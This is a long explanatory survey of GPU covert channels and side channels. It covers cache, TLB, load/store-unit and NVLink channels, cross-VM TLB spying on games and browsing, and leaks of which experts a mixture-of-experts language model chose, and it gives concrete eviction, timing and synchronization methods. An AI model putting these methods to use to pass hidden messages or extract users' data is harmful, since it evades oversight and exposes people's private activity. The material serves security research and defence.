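Software can remove the cause of the leak that Fu and colleagues found. They took the approval rule out of the model's instructions and had a separate program apply it to the model's output. The model then received the same input under both settings, and the spy's accuracy fell from 95.8 percent to 37.5 percent, counting cases where it gave no answer as errors.

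NVIDIA acknowledged Kim and colleagues' findings but said such leaks are hard to eliminate without a significant loss of performance. It advised customers with very sensitive work to keep untrusted programs off the same GPU or to separate them with MIG, which schedules each instance independently. Fu and colleagues tested MIG on an A100 and found that a timing loop in a neighbouring instance detected no sign of the victim. The protection depends on giving each tenant a separate instance. In their larger test, the spy and the agent shared an instance, and the attack worked.

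## How can two processes on one GPU exchange hidden messages?

Contention can carry much more information when the program causing it is trying to communicate. In *(Mis)managed*, Nayak, B. and colleagues (2021) modified a GPU database library so that it leaked rows of data while inserting new ones. For each bit, the library either accessed certain memory addresses or left them alone, and a second program on the same GPU worked out the bit by timing its own accesses, so the rows didn't have to pass through a network or a shared file.

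The library is the sender here, and the second program is the receiver. They have to run where they share a component (co-residence), agree on what stands for a 1 and a 0 (encoding), and know when each bit starts (synchronization). The receiver also has to turn its timings back into bits (decoding). Most GPU channels also use parallel lanes, which are copies of the channel running side by side.

### One bit through a cache

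Naghibijouybari, Khasawneh and Abu-Ghazaleh (2017) presented an early set of GPU covert channels in *Constructing and Characterizing Covert Channels on GPGPUs*. They tested three GPUs, including a Tesla K40C with 15 SMs.

The researchers first had to get the sender and receiver onto the same streaming multiprocessor (SM). A kernel's threads are grouped into blocks, and each block runs on one SM. NVIDIA does not publish how the GPU assigns blocks to SMs, so they launched two kernels and recorded each block's SM and its start and stop times. The GPU assigned the first kernel's blocks to the SMs roughly in turn, then put the second kernel's blocks wherever there was room. On a GPU with 15 SMs, if both programs launch 15 small blocks, each SM gets one from the sender and one from the receiver.

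The two programs then communicated through each SM's 2 KB constant cache, which has eight sets of four entries each. They sent each bit with one round of Prime+Probe on an agreed set. The receiver filled the set, and the sender then pushed out the receiver's four entries to send a 1 or did nothing to send a 0. When the receiver read its entries again, a time of about 49 clock cycles meant 0, and about 112 meant 1.

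Any threshold near the middle, such as 80 cycles, separates the two cases. Synchronization was harder. At first, the researchers launched a new pair of kernels for every bit and repeated the bit 20 times to make sure the kernels overlapped. This limited the channel to about 40 kilobits per second (kb/s).

The improved version kept the kernels running and used three cache sets for each bit instead of one. The sender filled the first set to announce a bit, the receiver filled the second to show that it was ready, and the sender then transmitted the bit through the third. If a signal did not arrive in time, the waiting program repeated its previous step, so the two couldn't get stuck waiting for each other. The channel reached 75 kb/s because it no longer had to launch new kernels.

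The researchers also sent data through the five sets that were still free, which let them send six bits per handshake and raised the rate to 285 kb/s. With all 15 SMs in use, the channel reached 4.25 megabits per second (Mb/s) without errors.

The same team also built a channel that does not depend on memory. Each SM has special function units that calculate functions such as sine. On the K40C, a sine calculation took the receiver about 18 cycles when the sender was idle and 24 when the sender was also calculating sines. Only threads that shared one of the SM's four schedulers slowed each other down, so each SM could provide four parallel channels. Together, the channels across the chip reached 1.2 Mb/s.

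A third program could disturb these channels by using the same components. To prevent this, the receiver requested all 48 KB of an SM's shared memory, a fast working area for blocks of threads, while the sender requested none. Any other kernel that needed shared memory then had to wait. The cache channel still worked without errors when the researchers ran benchmark programs alongside it.

However, the sender and receiver ran in separate streams, or queues of work, inside one process. The experiments therefore measured what the hardware leaks but did not send a message between processes.

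### One bit through a shared link

The 80 SMs of a V100, a data-centre GPU from 2017, come in pairs. In *Network-on-Chip Microarchitecture-based Covert Channel in GPUs*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2021) found that the two SMs in each pair share a link to the on-chip network, which connects them to the L2 cache. When both SMs wrote data as fast as they could, each took twice as long to finish as it did alone.

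The sender floods the link with writes to send a 1 and stays idle to send a 0. The receiver runs on the other SM of the pair and times its own accesses to the L2 cache. If they are slow, the sender is using the link, and the bit is a 1.

This delay disappears as soon as the sender stops, unlike the effect of displacing a cache entry. The receiver has to measure during the transmission, so the two programs need closely matched clocks. Ahn and colleagues used the cycle counter in each SM. The counters of paired SMs differed by fewer than five cycles on average, while an L2 cache access took 200 to 250. Both programs could therefore divide time into slots of an agreed length without exchanging signals. Small errors still added up, so the programs realigned at regular intervals by waiting for the last digits of their counters to reach an agreed value.

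The sender also has to create enough traffic. A GPU normally merges memory requests from a group of 32 threads when the threads read or write neighbouring addresses. When the sender's requests were merged, more than half the bits were wrong. The error rate fell to about 0.1 percent when the sender and receiver both spread out their addresses so that each group made 32 separate requests.

One pair of SMs carried about 1 Mb/s, and all 40 pairs together carried about 24 Mb/s, with almost no errors. Ahn and colleagues also sent two bits per slot by using four levels of traffic, which raised the rate by a factor of about 1.6 but caused more errors. Most of their tests used streams, but they confirmed the channel was just as fast between separate processes under MPS. They also reproduced it on a V100 in Amazon's cloud.

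### How much information gets through

A fast channel with many errors may carry less information than a slower, cleaner one. To compare them, researchers can calculate the channel's capacity, the highest rate at which it could reliably carry a message with ideal error correction:

C = R(1 − H(e))

R is the raw rate in bits per second, and e is the share of bits that arrive wrong. H is the binary entropy function:

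H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

H(e) is the fraction of each transmitted bit lost to errors. If a channel sends 10,000 bits per second and 5 percent of them arrive wrong, H(0.05) is about 0.286, so the capacity is 10,000 × 0.714, or about 7,140 bits per second. The loss is nearly 29 percent, rather than 5 percent, because the receiver doesn't know which bits are wrong. At an error rate of 50 percent, the capacity is zero because the received bits are no more accurate than random guesses.

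Ahn and colleagues also built a channel for programs that can't run on the same pair of SMs. It uses a link shared by a group of up to seven pairs. Using all six groups on the chip, the channel ran at just under 4 Mb/s with about 3 percent errors, which gives a capacity of about 3.2 Mb/s.

The formula assumes that noise flips bits independently and that a 0 is as likely to flip as a 1. Real contention can violate the second assumption. For example, traffic from a third program is more likely to make a 0 look like a 1 than to make a 1 look like a 0.

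The formula also assumes that no bits are lost or added. If the sender transmits 10110010 and the receiver misses the second bit, the receiver records 1110010. Four of those seven bits differ from the original bits in the same positions, although only one bit was lost. According to *Bounds on the Capacity of Random Insertion and Deletion-Additive Noise Channels* (2011), researchers could not calculate the exact capacity of a channel that loses bits, only upper and lower limits that were often far apart. A reported rate and error percentage therefore give a reliable capacity only if the two programs stay synchronized.

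### A channel through address translation

The database leak used the TLB, the cache for address translations. Nayak and colleagues found three levels of TLB on a GTX 1080 Ti, a desktop GPU from 2017. All SMs share the third level, so the sender and receiver don't need to be on the same SM or the same pair of SMs.

The first two levels make this channel harder to use because they can serve a repeated request before it reaches the third. To get past them, each program accessed 17 addresses, one more than the 16 translations the first level can hold. All 17 also belonged to the same second-level set, which holds eight entries plus one spare.

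In the third level, the 17 addresses fell into three sets that held eight entries each. The receiver's addresses needed five or six entries in each set, and so did the sender's. When the sender accessed its group, the sets overflowed, evicting some of the receiver's entries. The sender did this to send a 0 and stayed idle to send a 1.

The programs used two more groups of addresses for a handshake like the one from 2017. Each lane therefore took up nine of the third level's 128 sets, so 14 lanes fit. The channel reached 81 kb/s under MPS but only about 2 kb/s under time slicing, because the GPU had to switch between the programs for every bit.

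Both figures are the fastest error-free results from repeated runs. Average error rates were higher, especially without MPS. On GPUs of this generation, MPS put all its programs into a single address space, so the two processes were less isolated than they would be on later GPUs.

### Two channels inside the load/store unit

Almost every instruction that reads or writes memory passes through its SM's load/store unit. In November 2026, Han and Talbot published measurements of how this unit works on the V100, A100 and H100. They found two steps at which one program's reads delay another's, and built a covert channel from each.

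In the first step, tag lookup, the unit checks whether the data is in the L1 cache. A group of 32 threads can request up to 32 cache lines (128-byte pieces of memory) at once. Four circuits check one line each per cycle, and a line's address determines which circuit checks it. If the 32 lines are spread evenly, the lookup takes eight cycles. If they all go to the same circuit, it takes 32. The circuits handle only one read instruction at a time, so a slow lookup delays every other read on the SM that needs a tag lookup.

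The second step, bank access, fetches the data. The L1 cache's memory consists of 32 banks. When several threads read different words from one bank, the reads happen one at a time, and each takes two cycles. In the worst case, this step takes 64 cycles for one read instruction. An SM can serve two such instructions at once, so the sender has to keep both paths busy.

Both programs divide time into slots using a GPU-wide clock. To send a 1, the sender chooses addresses that make its own reads as slow as possible. The receiver issues reads that would normally be fast and averages their times over each slot. Afterwards, it takes the median of all the slot averages on an SM and labels each slot above the median a 1. This works only if about half the bits are 1s, which a sender could arrange by scrambling its message. Other channels set the threshold in advance. For example, the sender in *A Footprint-Sensitive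 Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* first transmits a short training pattern.

In 2017, Naghibijouybari and colleagues concluded that bank conflicts were no use for covert communication because conflicts in one program hardly affected another's timing. Han and Talbot's result may differ because they used newer GPUs, or because their sender deliberately blocks both paths.

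| Channel | GPU | Sharing mode | Highest reported rate | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant cache (2017) | Tesla K40C | Streams in one process | 4.25 Mb/s | None |
| Special function units (2017) | Tesla K40C | Streams in one process | 1.2 Mb/s | Not stated |
| Third-level TLB (2021) | GTX 1080 Ti | MPS | 81 kb/s | None in the best run |
| On-chip network, SM pairs (2021) | V100 | Streams, confirmed under MPS | 24 Mb/s | Near zero |
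| Bank access (2026) | V100 / A100 / H100 | MPS | 11.4 / 18.0 / 29.3 Mb/s | Below 1% |
| Tag lookup (2026) | V100 / A100 / H100 | MPS | 20.0 / 27.0 / 44.0 Mb/s | Below 1% |

Ahn and colleagues warn that comparing rates from different GPUs may not be fair. On the V100, the tag-lookup channel is a little slower than their network channel. The tag-lookup channel is more than twice as fast on the H100 as on the V100, mostly because the H100 has 132 SMs instead of 80, each with its own sender and receiver. The rate per SM rises only from 250 to about 333 kb/s. The 2017 cache channel already carried about 283 kb/s per SM, so the much higher totals since then come mainly from chips with more SMs.

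Han and Talbot also recovered the AES key through these two steps. On the H100, the attack took 25 million timings with bank access and 1 million with tag lookup. Their slowdown attack caused a 750-fold slowdown on the A100 with a single group of threads, and a 1,221-fold slowdown with one group on every SM.

Similar covert channels can cross stronger boundaries. *NVBleed* (2025) demonstrated them between GPUs joined by NVLink, and Nazaraliyev and colleagues demonstrated them between MIG instances.

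### When the sender is an unwitting victim

A covert channel shows that a component can carry information between programs, so it often points to a possible side channel. For example, Ahn and colleagues suggest that a spy could use the shared link to estimate how often a neighbour's reads miss the L1 cache, since each miss sends a request over the link. But a victim doesn't help the spy by choosing convenient SMs, signalling when a layer begins, or picking the addresses that cause the longest delays.

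The spy therefore has to measure continuously and find the boundaries between operations itself. It also has no code agreed with the victim. A slow read might come from a large layer, a different kind of layer or a third program, so the spy has to learn the patterns from workloads it has recorded before. The capacity formula is little help in estimating how much such an attack reveals, because the victim isn't choosing its activity to convey as many bits as possible. A component that carries 44 Mb/s between accomplices won't leak a victim's secrets at that speed, and may not leak some of them at all.

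*TEXAS*, Motta's 2026 master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, tested this kind of attack on three consumer GPUs, the RTX 3050, 4070 and 5070. One spy kernel timed reads from random places in texture memory. Another timed copies from the GPU's main memory to shared memory, which use a dedicated path on recent NVIDIA chips. The two spies ran one after the other to avoid interfering with each other, so the victim had to keep running the same workload through both sessions. A classifier then combined the two traces.

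The victims were 25 neural networks and five cryptocurrency-mining programs on the RTX 4070, and a smaller selection on the other two GPUs. The classifier identified the general type of workload, such as an image classifier or a language model, with an F1 score above 0.90 on all three GPUs. Identifying the exact model was harder. On the RTX 4070, F1 was 0.96 for recurrent networks, but only 0.63 for three versions of the image classifier DenseNet that differ mainly in their number of layers. The attack couldn't tell the mining programs apart because they all used memory in much the same way.

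It is unclear how much the second spy helped. The texture spy alone scored about 0.93 on four of the five workload types, and the copy spy alone scored about 0.70. The combined classifier's score isn't directly comparable because its test covered all five types, including image generators, which it often confused with language models.

The source of the signal is also uncertain. Motta attributes the delays to competition for shared hardware, but the programs ran without MPS and probably took turns on the GPU. Some of the signal may therefore have come from cache entries that the victim displaced during its turn. An attacker would also need to retrain the classifier for each GPU model, and the classifier would probably label an unfamiliar workload as one it was trained on.

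## Can a neighbour see which memory another program uses, even across virtual machines?

A timing loop measures how long a neighbour holds the GPU. A spy program that monitors a shared cache or TLB can also learn roughly which parts of memory the neighbour has used. Even opening a web page or pressing a key can leave a recognisable pattern across the cache or TLB sets.

### Why this is harder than on a CPU

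Researchers have studied cache attacks on CPUs for about two decades. *Invalidate+Compare* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) explains why the same methods work poorly on NVIDIA's GPUs.

An attacker using Prime+Probe needs addresses that share a cache set. The L2 cache uses an undocumented hash function to assign physical addresses to sets. Zhang and colleagues could not work out this function, so they searched by trial and error for groups of addresses that push each other out of the cache. An attacker needs to do this only once for each GPU model, because all cards of the same model assign addresses the same way and NVIDIA's driver allocates memory in a predictable order.

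With time slicing, an attacker also learns little from knowing that the victim used a particular L2 set, because a GPU runs so many threads that a program can touch nearly every set in a single turn. Switching between programs disturbs the cache too, so even a victim that ran an empty loop seemed to use many sets.

The GPU's clock speed can also vary, from 210 to 2,100 MHz on an RTX 3080. At full speed, a read from the L2 cache takes about 530 clock cycles. At about 550 MHz, a read from main memory takes roughly the same number, so a spy that counts cycles can confuse the two.

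### Detecting contention without a timer

Invalidate+Compare avoids the clock problem by checking values instead of times. When the L2 cache pushes out data that a program has changed, it normally saves the new value to main memory. NVIDIA's GPUs since the Ampere generation also have an instruction that discards data from the cache without saving it. The attack combines the two:

1. The spy chooses 16 addresses in one L2 set. It writes new values to seven of them and reads the other nine, which fills the set.
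2. It waits for the victim to take a turn.
3. It discards the seven changed entries from the cache and reads their addresses again.
4. If an address has its new value, the cache had already pushed that entry out and saved it. If it has its old value, the entry was still in the cache, and the change was lost when the spy discarded it.

Suppose the seven addresses hold 0 in main memory and the spy changes them all to 1 in the cache. After the victim's turn, the spy reads 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. The cache pushed out the three oldest changed entries, so the contention level is 3 on a scale from 0 to 7. If the victim uses the cache so heavily that the result is always 7, the spy can read its nine addresses before writing the seven. The cache then pushes out the nine before the seven changed entries.

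The spy also has to detect when the victim has run. The cycle counter on an RTX 4060 doesn't reveal this, because it stops while other programs run. Zhang and colleagues instead used the L1 caches, which the GPU empties at every switch between programs. One SM keeps increasing a number in memory, while the others keep reading outdated copies of it from their own L1 caches. When those copies change, the GPU must have switched to another program and back.

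### Websites and an on-screen keyboard

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on three desktop GPUs, with the spy running as an ordinary program on the victim's computer. In the first case study, the victim opened one of 50 popular websites in Chrome while the spy recorded contention for five seconds. In the second, the victim typed on Ubuntu's on-screen keyboard. The system redraws only the area around a pressed key, so different keys use different parts of GPU memory.

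| GPU | Accuracy, 50 websites | Accuracy, 26 letters | Accuracy, letters, digits and switch keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060 | 98.4% | 83.1% | 68.6% |
| RTX 3080 | 98.9% | 98.1% | 77.3% |
| RTX 4060 | 99.0% | 67.7% | 67.3% |

The website classifier also worked with 97.7 percent accuracy on a second computer with a different brand of RTX 3080. A week after training, accuracy had fallen to 82.4 percent because the sites had changed, though the right site was still among the top three predictions about 93 percent of the time. The victim visited only the 50 sites in the training data, so the test doesn't show how the classifier would handle other pages.

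The RTX 4060 probably did worst on letters because its L2 cache has 12,288 sets and the spy monitored only 1,472 of them. Zhang and colleagues tried to recover four common login passwords and got many keystrokes right, but never a complete password. The closest result was for "123456" on the RTX 3080, with one error in seven keystrokes, counting the switch to digits as a keystroke. The attack also requires the keyboard to occupy the same part of GPU memory as it did during training, which normally happens when the user returns to an idle computer.

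### Crossing into another virtual machine

*Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks* (Jin, Guo and Zhang, February 2026) describes an attack between virtual machines that share a physical GPU through NVIDIA's vGPU software. The spy rents one of these machines and doesn't need to run a program on the victim's.

Because the virtual machines take turns, the spy needs a signal that survives the switch. Jin and colleagues chose the TLB over the L2 cache. A busy victim can overwrite the cache in one turn, but it displaces fewer TLB entries because each covers much more memory than a cache line. Researchers had also worked out how NVIDIA's TLBs assign addresses to sets. Programs under vGPU used the same virtual addresses on every run, which made their traces more consistent.

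The target was the A10, a GPU that cloud providers often use for vGPU. Its third-level TLB has 256 sets of eight entries, which all the SMs share. (The first version of MIG also left this level shared between instances.)

The spy first needs enough memory to fill any set it chooses. GPU memory is divided into pages, and each TLB entry covers 16 neighbouring pages. CUDA programs under vGPU can only use 2 MB pages, so each entry covers 32 MB. The spy would therefore need 256 × 8 × 32 MB, or 64 GB, but the A10 has only 24 GB. Graphics programs use 64 KB pages, which reduce the requirement to 2 GB, but the system stops their code after a second or two. Jin and colleagues therefore allocated memory through Vulkan, a graphics interface, and imported it into CUDA. This kept the pages at 64 KB and let the CUDA program run as long as necessary.

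Next, the spy has to find pages that collide, which are pages whose translations go into the same set. The set number has eight bits, and the A10 calculates each bit by XORing three or four bits of the virtual address. The spy can therefore calculate the set for every page it owns. Eight pages with the same set number, each from a different 1 MB block, are enough to fill a set.

Each round of the attack then goes as follows:

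1. The spy clears the first two TLB levels and fills all 256 third-level sets with its own entries. It also empties the L2 cache, so that cached data can't distort the timings.
2. It reads the GPU's clock in a tight loop. A sudden jump, usually of about 2 milliseconds, means that another virtual machine has had a turn.
3. It reads its pages again in reverse order and times each set.

The reverse order matters because the TLB always replaces the entry unused for longest. If the victim had displaced one entry and the spy read its pages in the original order, the first read would miss, and reloading that entry would push out the next one, until all eight reads had missed. In reverse order, only one read misses, so the total time shows how many of the eight entries the victim displaced. The spy needs this count because a game can touch nearly every set in one turn.

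Jin and colleagues found that when many GPU threads probed at once, even sets the victim had not touched looked slow. They solved this by having each SM probe its sets one at a time. The spy also checks each set from a different SM than the one that filled it, because the original SM may still have the translation in a lower-level TLB. Even with these precautions, each round of the spy's work takes only about 0.1 milliseconds, which easily fits into its turn.

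### Hidden opponents and virtual desktops

Jin and colleagues ran both case studies on their own server. The attacker and the victim each had a virtual machine with a third of an A10 GPU, and the victim's machine ran Windows 11.

In the first, the victim was playing Counter-Strike 2, a shooting game in which players often hide and wait for opponents. The attacker was in the same match and used the virtual machine only to spy. The TLB traces clearly showed whether the victim was moving or standing still, because a moving player's computer has to draw more new scenery.

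To find where the victim was hiding, the attacker approached a likely spot and recorded TLB contention for five seconds. The attacker then moved to where the victim would be looking, but stayed behind a wall, and recorded for another five seconds. The two recordings differed slightly in how often certain TLB sets reached a particular level of contention. The game doesn't draw a character behind a wall, but Jin and colleagues suspect that it does a little GPU work to check whether the character is visible, which would explain the difference.

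They tested six hiding places on each of four maps. The difference between the two recordings exceeded the chosen threshold at the victim's real position on every map and at none of the 20 other positions. On the map called Mirage, for example, the difference was 0.062 at the victim's position and at most 0.008 elsewhere. The separation is clear, but the victim used only one hiding place per map, so the attack had only four chances to miss the victim. The attacker also had to choose the TLB sets and the threshold for each map in advance.

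In the larger website test, the victim opened 100 popular sites in Edge on a virtual desktop. Jin and colleagues trained a classifier on traces from a separate virtual machine, then tested it on traces of 20 visits per site from the victim's machine. It identified the correct site 91 percent of the time on average, compared with 1 percent for guessing. It made no errors on 44 sites but was right only 45 percent of the time on the two hardest. It sometimes confused related sites, such as outlook.com and live.com.

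NVIDIA decided that the problem was not a bug, but told the researchers that newer GPU designs would isolate the TLB better.

### What each paper means by "first"

Jin and colleagues variously describe their attacks as the first on virtualized GPUs in cloud settings, the first on virtualized GPUs now available in public clouds, and, most broadly, the first between virtual machines on virtualized GPUs. The broadest claim is wrong, because Liu and colleagues had already run such an attack on an Intel GPU in 2019. Jin and colleagues do not cite that work.

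The narrower claims are more reasonable, since the 2019 study used a GPU built into a desktop processor. Jin and colleagues confirmed that their memory trick worked on Azure, Vultr and Alibaba Cloud, and recorded background activity on Azure and Alibaba Cloud, but they did not attack anyone in a public cloud either.

Liu and colleagues timed a whole kernel, which gave them one number per measurement, while the TLB attack measures contention in 256 sets. The attack in the 2019 paper only tells five known neural networks apart, which is model fingerprinting, although the paper calls it "model extraction".

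Zhang and colleagues claim to have developed the first GPU cache attacks that work without a timer. Other researchers had already used timed cache attacks on GPUs, including from one GPU to another.

### Which experts a language model uses

Memory access can also reveal something about the text a language model is processing. In a mixture-of-experts model, like the one in *PolicySniff*, each expert has its own weights in memory, so a spy may be able to detect which experts the model chose for a piece of text. In *MoEcho*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to infer users' text from these choices. They describe their work as the first security analysis of such leaks from a running mixture-of-experts model.

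Ding and colleagues mainly targeted DeepSeek-V2 Lite, which has 64 experts in each of 26 layers and uses six per layer for each token. In prefill, the software groups the prompt's tokens by expert, so a spy can learn only how many tokens each expert processes. They call this the expert load. In decode, the spy can learn which experts the model used for each token, which they call the expert sequence.

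They built one channel for each kind of information on a CPU and on a GPU:

| What the spy measures | CPU channel | GPU channel |
|---|---|---|
| Expert load, from the prompt | Cache occupancy (correlation with true load: 0.90) | Performance counters (0.99) |
| Expert sequence, from the answer | Pageout+Reload (99.2% of experts correct) | TLB Evict+Reload (94.3%) |

On the CPU, the spy estimated how long each expert ran by monitoring how much of the core's caches the model used. An expert with more tokens ran longer. On the GPU, an NVIDIA profiling tool reported the number of threads each expert used, and this number was proportional to the expert's number of tokens.

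To find the expert sequence on the CPU, the spy asked the operating system to move part of every expert out of memory. After the model had produced a token, the spy read those parts again. The parts that it could read quickly were already back in memory, so the model must have used those experts. The GPU version applied the same method to address translations. The spy cleared the third-level TLB by reading 4 GB of its own data, waited for one token, and then timed a read from each expert's weights. It made some mistakes because neighbouring experts shared TLB entries. For example, when the model used experts 60, 62 and 63, the spy also reported 61.

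The prompt attack used a classifier to infer details such as a patient's age or illness from the expert load, but it did not recover the user's wording. On artificial health records, the classifier was right 99.8 percent of the time with either the CPU or the GPU channel, but these records were short and followed a template the attacker knew. For free-form prompts, it picked the right illness out of 116 in 56.5 percent of short prompts and 68.8 percent of long ones, even when Ding and colleagues gave it the exact expert loads. Guessing would be right less than 1 percent of the time, so the choice of experts reveals the topic, but much less reliably than the 99.8 percent result suggests.

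The model's answers leaked more, because the spy could examine each token separately. The attack recovered 92.8 percent of the answer's tokens through the CPU and 82.5 percent through the GPU. Accuracy also depended on the training data. With exact expert sequences, it was above 90 percent when the training and test texts came from the same dataset, but between 68 and 86 percent when they came from different ones.

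Other users of the same model would make the attack harder. With three competing workloads, the GPU channel identified only 68.3 percent of the experts. The GPU attacks also need unusual access. NVIDIA's drivers reserve performance counters for administrators by default, and the TLB attack requires the spy to have read access to the same copy of the model as the victim. Programs that load the model separately would normally have separate copies and address translations.

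A spy can learn the length of a prompt without sharing the model. In October 2026, Nazaraliyev and colleagues reported this attack on Grace Hopper, an NVIDIA module that combines a CPU and a GPU. The module automatically moves frequently used pages from CPU memory to GPU memory. A spy in another MIG instance could measure delays in moving its own pages and use them to estimate how many tokens a language model had processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens.

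## What leaks between GPUs joined by NVLink?

A spy and its victim can use different GPUs. Large neural networks often need more memory than one GPU has, so many servers hold several GPUs that pass data to each other over NVLink. On the DGX-1, an NVIDIA server with eight P100 GPUs, each GPU could exchange 160 GB per second over NVLink, about five times as much as over PCIe.

NVLink also allows peer-to-peer access, in which a kernel on one GPU directly reads or writes the memory of another. The program reserves memory on the second GPU and uses it much like local memory, though each access takes longer. Jobs that run on several GPUs depend on this access.

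Peer-to-peer access creates two leaks. A spy can compete with the victim for space in the L2 cache of the victim's GPU, or for the NVLink connection. The cache attack works even if the victim uses only one GPU, and it reveals which cache sets the victim is using. The link attack works only if the victim sends data between GPUs, and it reveals only the timing and approximate size of those transfers.

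### Which GPU caches remote data

In *Spy in the GPU-box*, Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues (2023) first had to find out which cache holds the data that one GPU reads from another. They ran a kernel on one GPU of a DGX-1 and put its data in either that GPU's memory or another's. They read the data twice, first from main memory and then from whichever cache now held it. The read times fell into four groups, from just over 200 clock cycles to over 850. From fastest to slowest, these were local cache reads, local main memory reads, remote cache reads and remote main memory reads.

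In another test, GPU 1 read from a buffer in GPU 0's memory, and then GPU 2 read from the same buffer. Data that GPU 1 had already read reached GPU 2 quickly, so it must have been in GPU 0's cache. A CPU core normally keeps a copy of what it reads in its own cache, but Dutta and colleagues believe NVIDIA avoided this because GPUs with their own copies would have to keep them consistent.

This design lets a program on GPU 1 evict another program's data from GPU 0's cache without running a kernel on GPU 0. It only has to allocate some memory on GPU 0 and read it over NVLink.

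Each GPU, however, keeps the address translations it needs in its own TLB. The evidence is that GPU 2's first read from the buffer took about as long as GPU 1's had, although GPU 1 had already used the same memory page. The TLB attacks that work between programs on one GPU therefore can't work across NVLink in this way.

### Finding addresses that collide

To use Prime+Probe on the remote cache, the spy needs groups of addresses that each fill one cache set. Dutta and colleagues searched for these groups by loading a target address, reading a series of others, and checking whether the target was still in the cache. Reading 16 addresses that map to the target's set reliably evicted it, so they concluded that each set holds 16 lines and that the cache replaces the least recently used one. The P100's L2 cache holds 4 MB in 128-byte lines, so it has 2,048 sets of 16 lines.

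The spy also has to check that no two of its groups belong to the same set. If two did, they would push each other out, and the spy would mistake its own activity for the victim's. To test a pair, the spy combines addresses from both groups. If reading more than 16 of them causes misses, the groups share a set, and the spy discards one of the groups.

The groups usually stayed valid from one run to the next, so the attacker rarely had to repeat the search. This surprised the researchers, because the cache assigns sets by physical address, and a program may get different physical memory each time it runs. They suspect that the driver allocates large blocks in long consecutive stretches, which would keep the same addresses colliding even if the whole group moved to another set.

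Running on a different GPU also gives the spy cleaner measurements. It stores its timings on its own GPU, so recording them doesn't disturb the cache it is measuring.

### A covert channel through the remote cache

In the covert channel, the sender runs on GPU A and the receiver on GPU B, but both put their data in GPU A's memory. Each program can identify groups of its own addresses that collide in the cache, but not the physical set each group belongs to. To find a set in common, each program repeatedly reads one of its groups. If both programs slow down, the two groups share a set.

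After that, the channel works like the single-GPU cache channels. The receiver's reads took about 630 cycles for a 0 and 950 for a 1. The researchers tuned the sender's speed to match the receiver's, rather than having the two exchange signals before each bit.

They sent a one-million-bit message 1,000 times. With four cache sets in parallel, they reported 3.95 MB/s and an average error rate of 1.3 percent. More sets made the channel faster but caused more errors.

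The printed figure of 3.95 megabytes per second may be a mistake for megabits. In megabytes, it equals about 32 Mb/s, or 8 Mb/s for each of the four sets. A P100 runs at up to about 1.5 billion cycles per second, so each set would have to deliver a bit roughly every 190 cycles, but even the fastest remote read took the receiver 630 cycles. At 3.95 megabits per second, each set would have about 1,500 cycles per bit, enough for one or two reads. The channel would then be about as fast as the constant-cache channel from 2017, which reached 4.25 Mb/s inside one GPU.

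### What the remote cache reveals about a victim

In the first side-channel attack, the spy monitored 256 cache sets while a victim ran on another GPU. The researchers plotted the cache misses as an image, with time on one axis and cache sets on the other. They trained an image classifier to recognise six of NVIDIA's sample programs, including a matrix multiplication, a histogram and an option-pricing calculation.

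The classifier correctly identified the program in 99.91 percent of 7,200 test images, compared with about 17 percent for guessing. The researchers trained it on only 150 images per program and tested it on 1,200 per program, so the result doesn't rest on a small test set. But the six sample programs were easy to tell apart because their memory patterns were very different, and the researchers ran the attacks with no other programs on the server.

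The second victim was a small neural network that learned to recognise handwritten digits. It had one hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output), and the researchers varied the number of neurons in that layer. The spy monitored 1,024 sets, half the cache.

| Neurons in the hidden layer | Average number of misses |
|---|---|
| 64 | 5,653 |
| 128 | 6,846 |
| 256 | 8,744 |
| 512 | 10,197 |

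The misses increased with the size of the layer, but eight times as many neurons caused only 1.8 times as many misses. The same pattern also appeared twice in the traces, which showed that training consisted of two passes through the data.

Dutta and colleagues describe this as recovering the number of neurons, which slightly overstates the result. They report averages for four known sizes, but not how much single runs varied or how often a spy would choose the right size. A deeper network could also produce the same number of misses as a wider one. The experiment shows that the size of a layer affects a remote cache, but extracting a network's architecture would require much more.

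### Congestion on the link

Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Bridge*, measured delays on NVLink instead of cache misses. The spy copies a little data between two GPUs and times the copy, which takes longer when the link is busy. This is simpler than measuring cache misses because the spy doesn't need to find colliding addresses.

In one covert channel between two V100 GPUs, the sender copied 1.25 MB from GPU 1 to GPU 0 to send a 1 and stayed idle to send a 0. The receiver repeatedly copied 256 bytes the other way. These copies took about 28,000 cycles when the sender was idle and 68,000 when it was busy, so a threshold of 55,000 cycles separated the two cases. Four 1s in a row signaled that a message was about to start.

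The cause of the delay is uncertain. NVLink has separate lanes for each direction, and the sender's data travelled in the opposite direction to the receiver's, so the two streams didn't simply compete for the same lanes. The bottleneck could have been the requests for data, which also have to cross the link, or the GPUs' copying hardware, which both programs used. The cause hardly matters to someone using the covert channel, but a designer would need to know it to remove the leak.

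The reported speed also differs between versions of *Beyond the Bridge*. In the preprint, Zhang and colleagues reported 45.5 kb/s with 3.22 percent errors, based on five runs of 10,000 bits. The speed is the same in the April 2024 version and the May revision. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, where some of the researchers work, lists the two-page conference paper with a differently worded abstract that gives 33 kb/s. The US Department of Energy's record of the paper has the same figure.

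The laboratory's page dates from April 2025, but the conference was in May 2024, so 33 kb/s isn't necessarily a newer measurement. Correcting the preprint's figure for errors with the capacity formula gives about 36 kb/s, so that doesn't explain the difference either. The two abstracts may come from different drafts with different measurements. Both figures are in the tens of kilobits per second, which is fast enough to leak a password or an encryption key almost instantly, but leaking even a small model's weights would take hours.

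The side-channel experiment was more preliminary. Its victims were four molecular-dynamics simulations from OpenMM, a software package that can use several GPUs. The spy ran a small kernel that fetched data over NVLink and recorded how long each run took. The four traces looked different when plotted, but Zhang and colleagues had not yet trained a classifier, so they reported no accuracy.

They argue that a spy can use this attack without sharing a GPU with the victim. Their experiment doesn't fully test that, because it used only two GPUs, and a victim that used both would have shared one with the spy's kernel. Some of the delay could then have come from waiting for a turn on that GPU, as in the timing-loop attacks, rather than from traffic on the link.

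### NVBleed and the link's counters

*NVBleed* (2025), by much the same team, studies the link more fully. One of its attacks again uses contention. The covert channel based on it reached 70.59 kb/s with 4.78 percent errors, for a capacity of about 51 kb/s, roughly 40 percent more than that of the preprint's channel.

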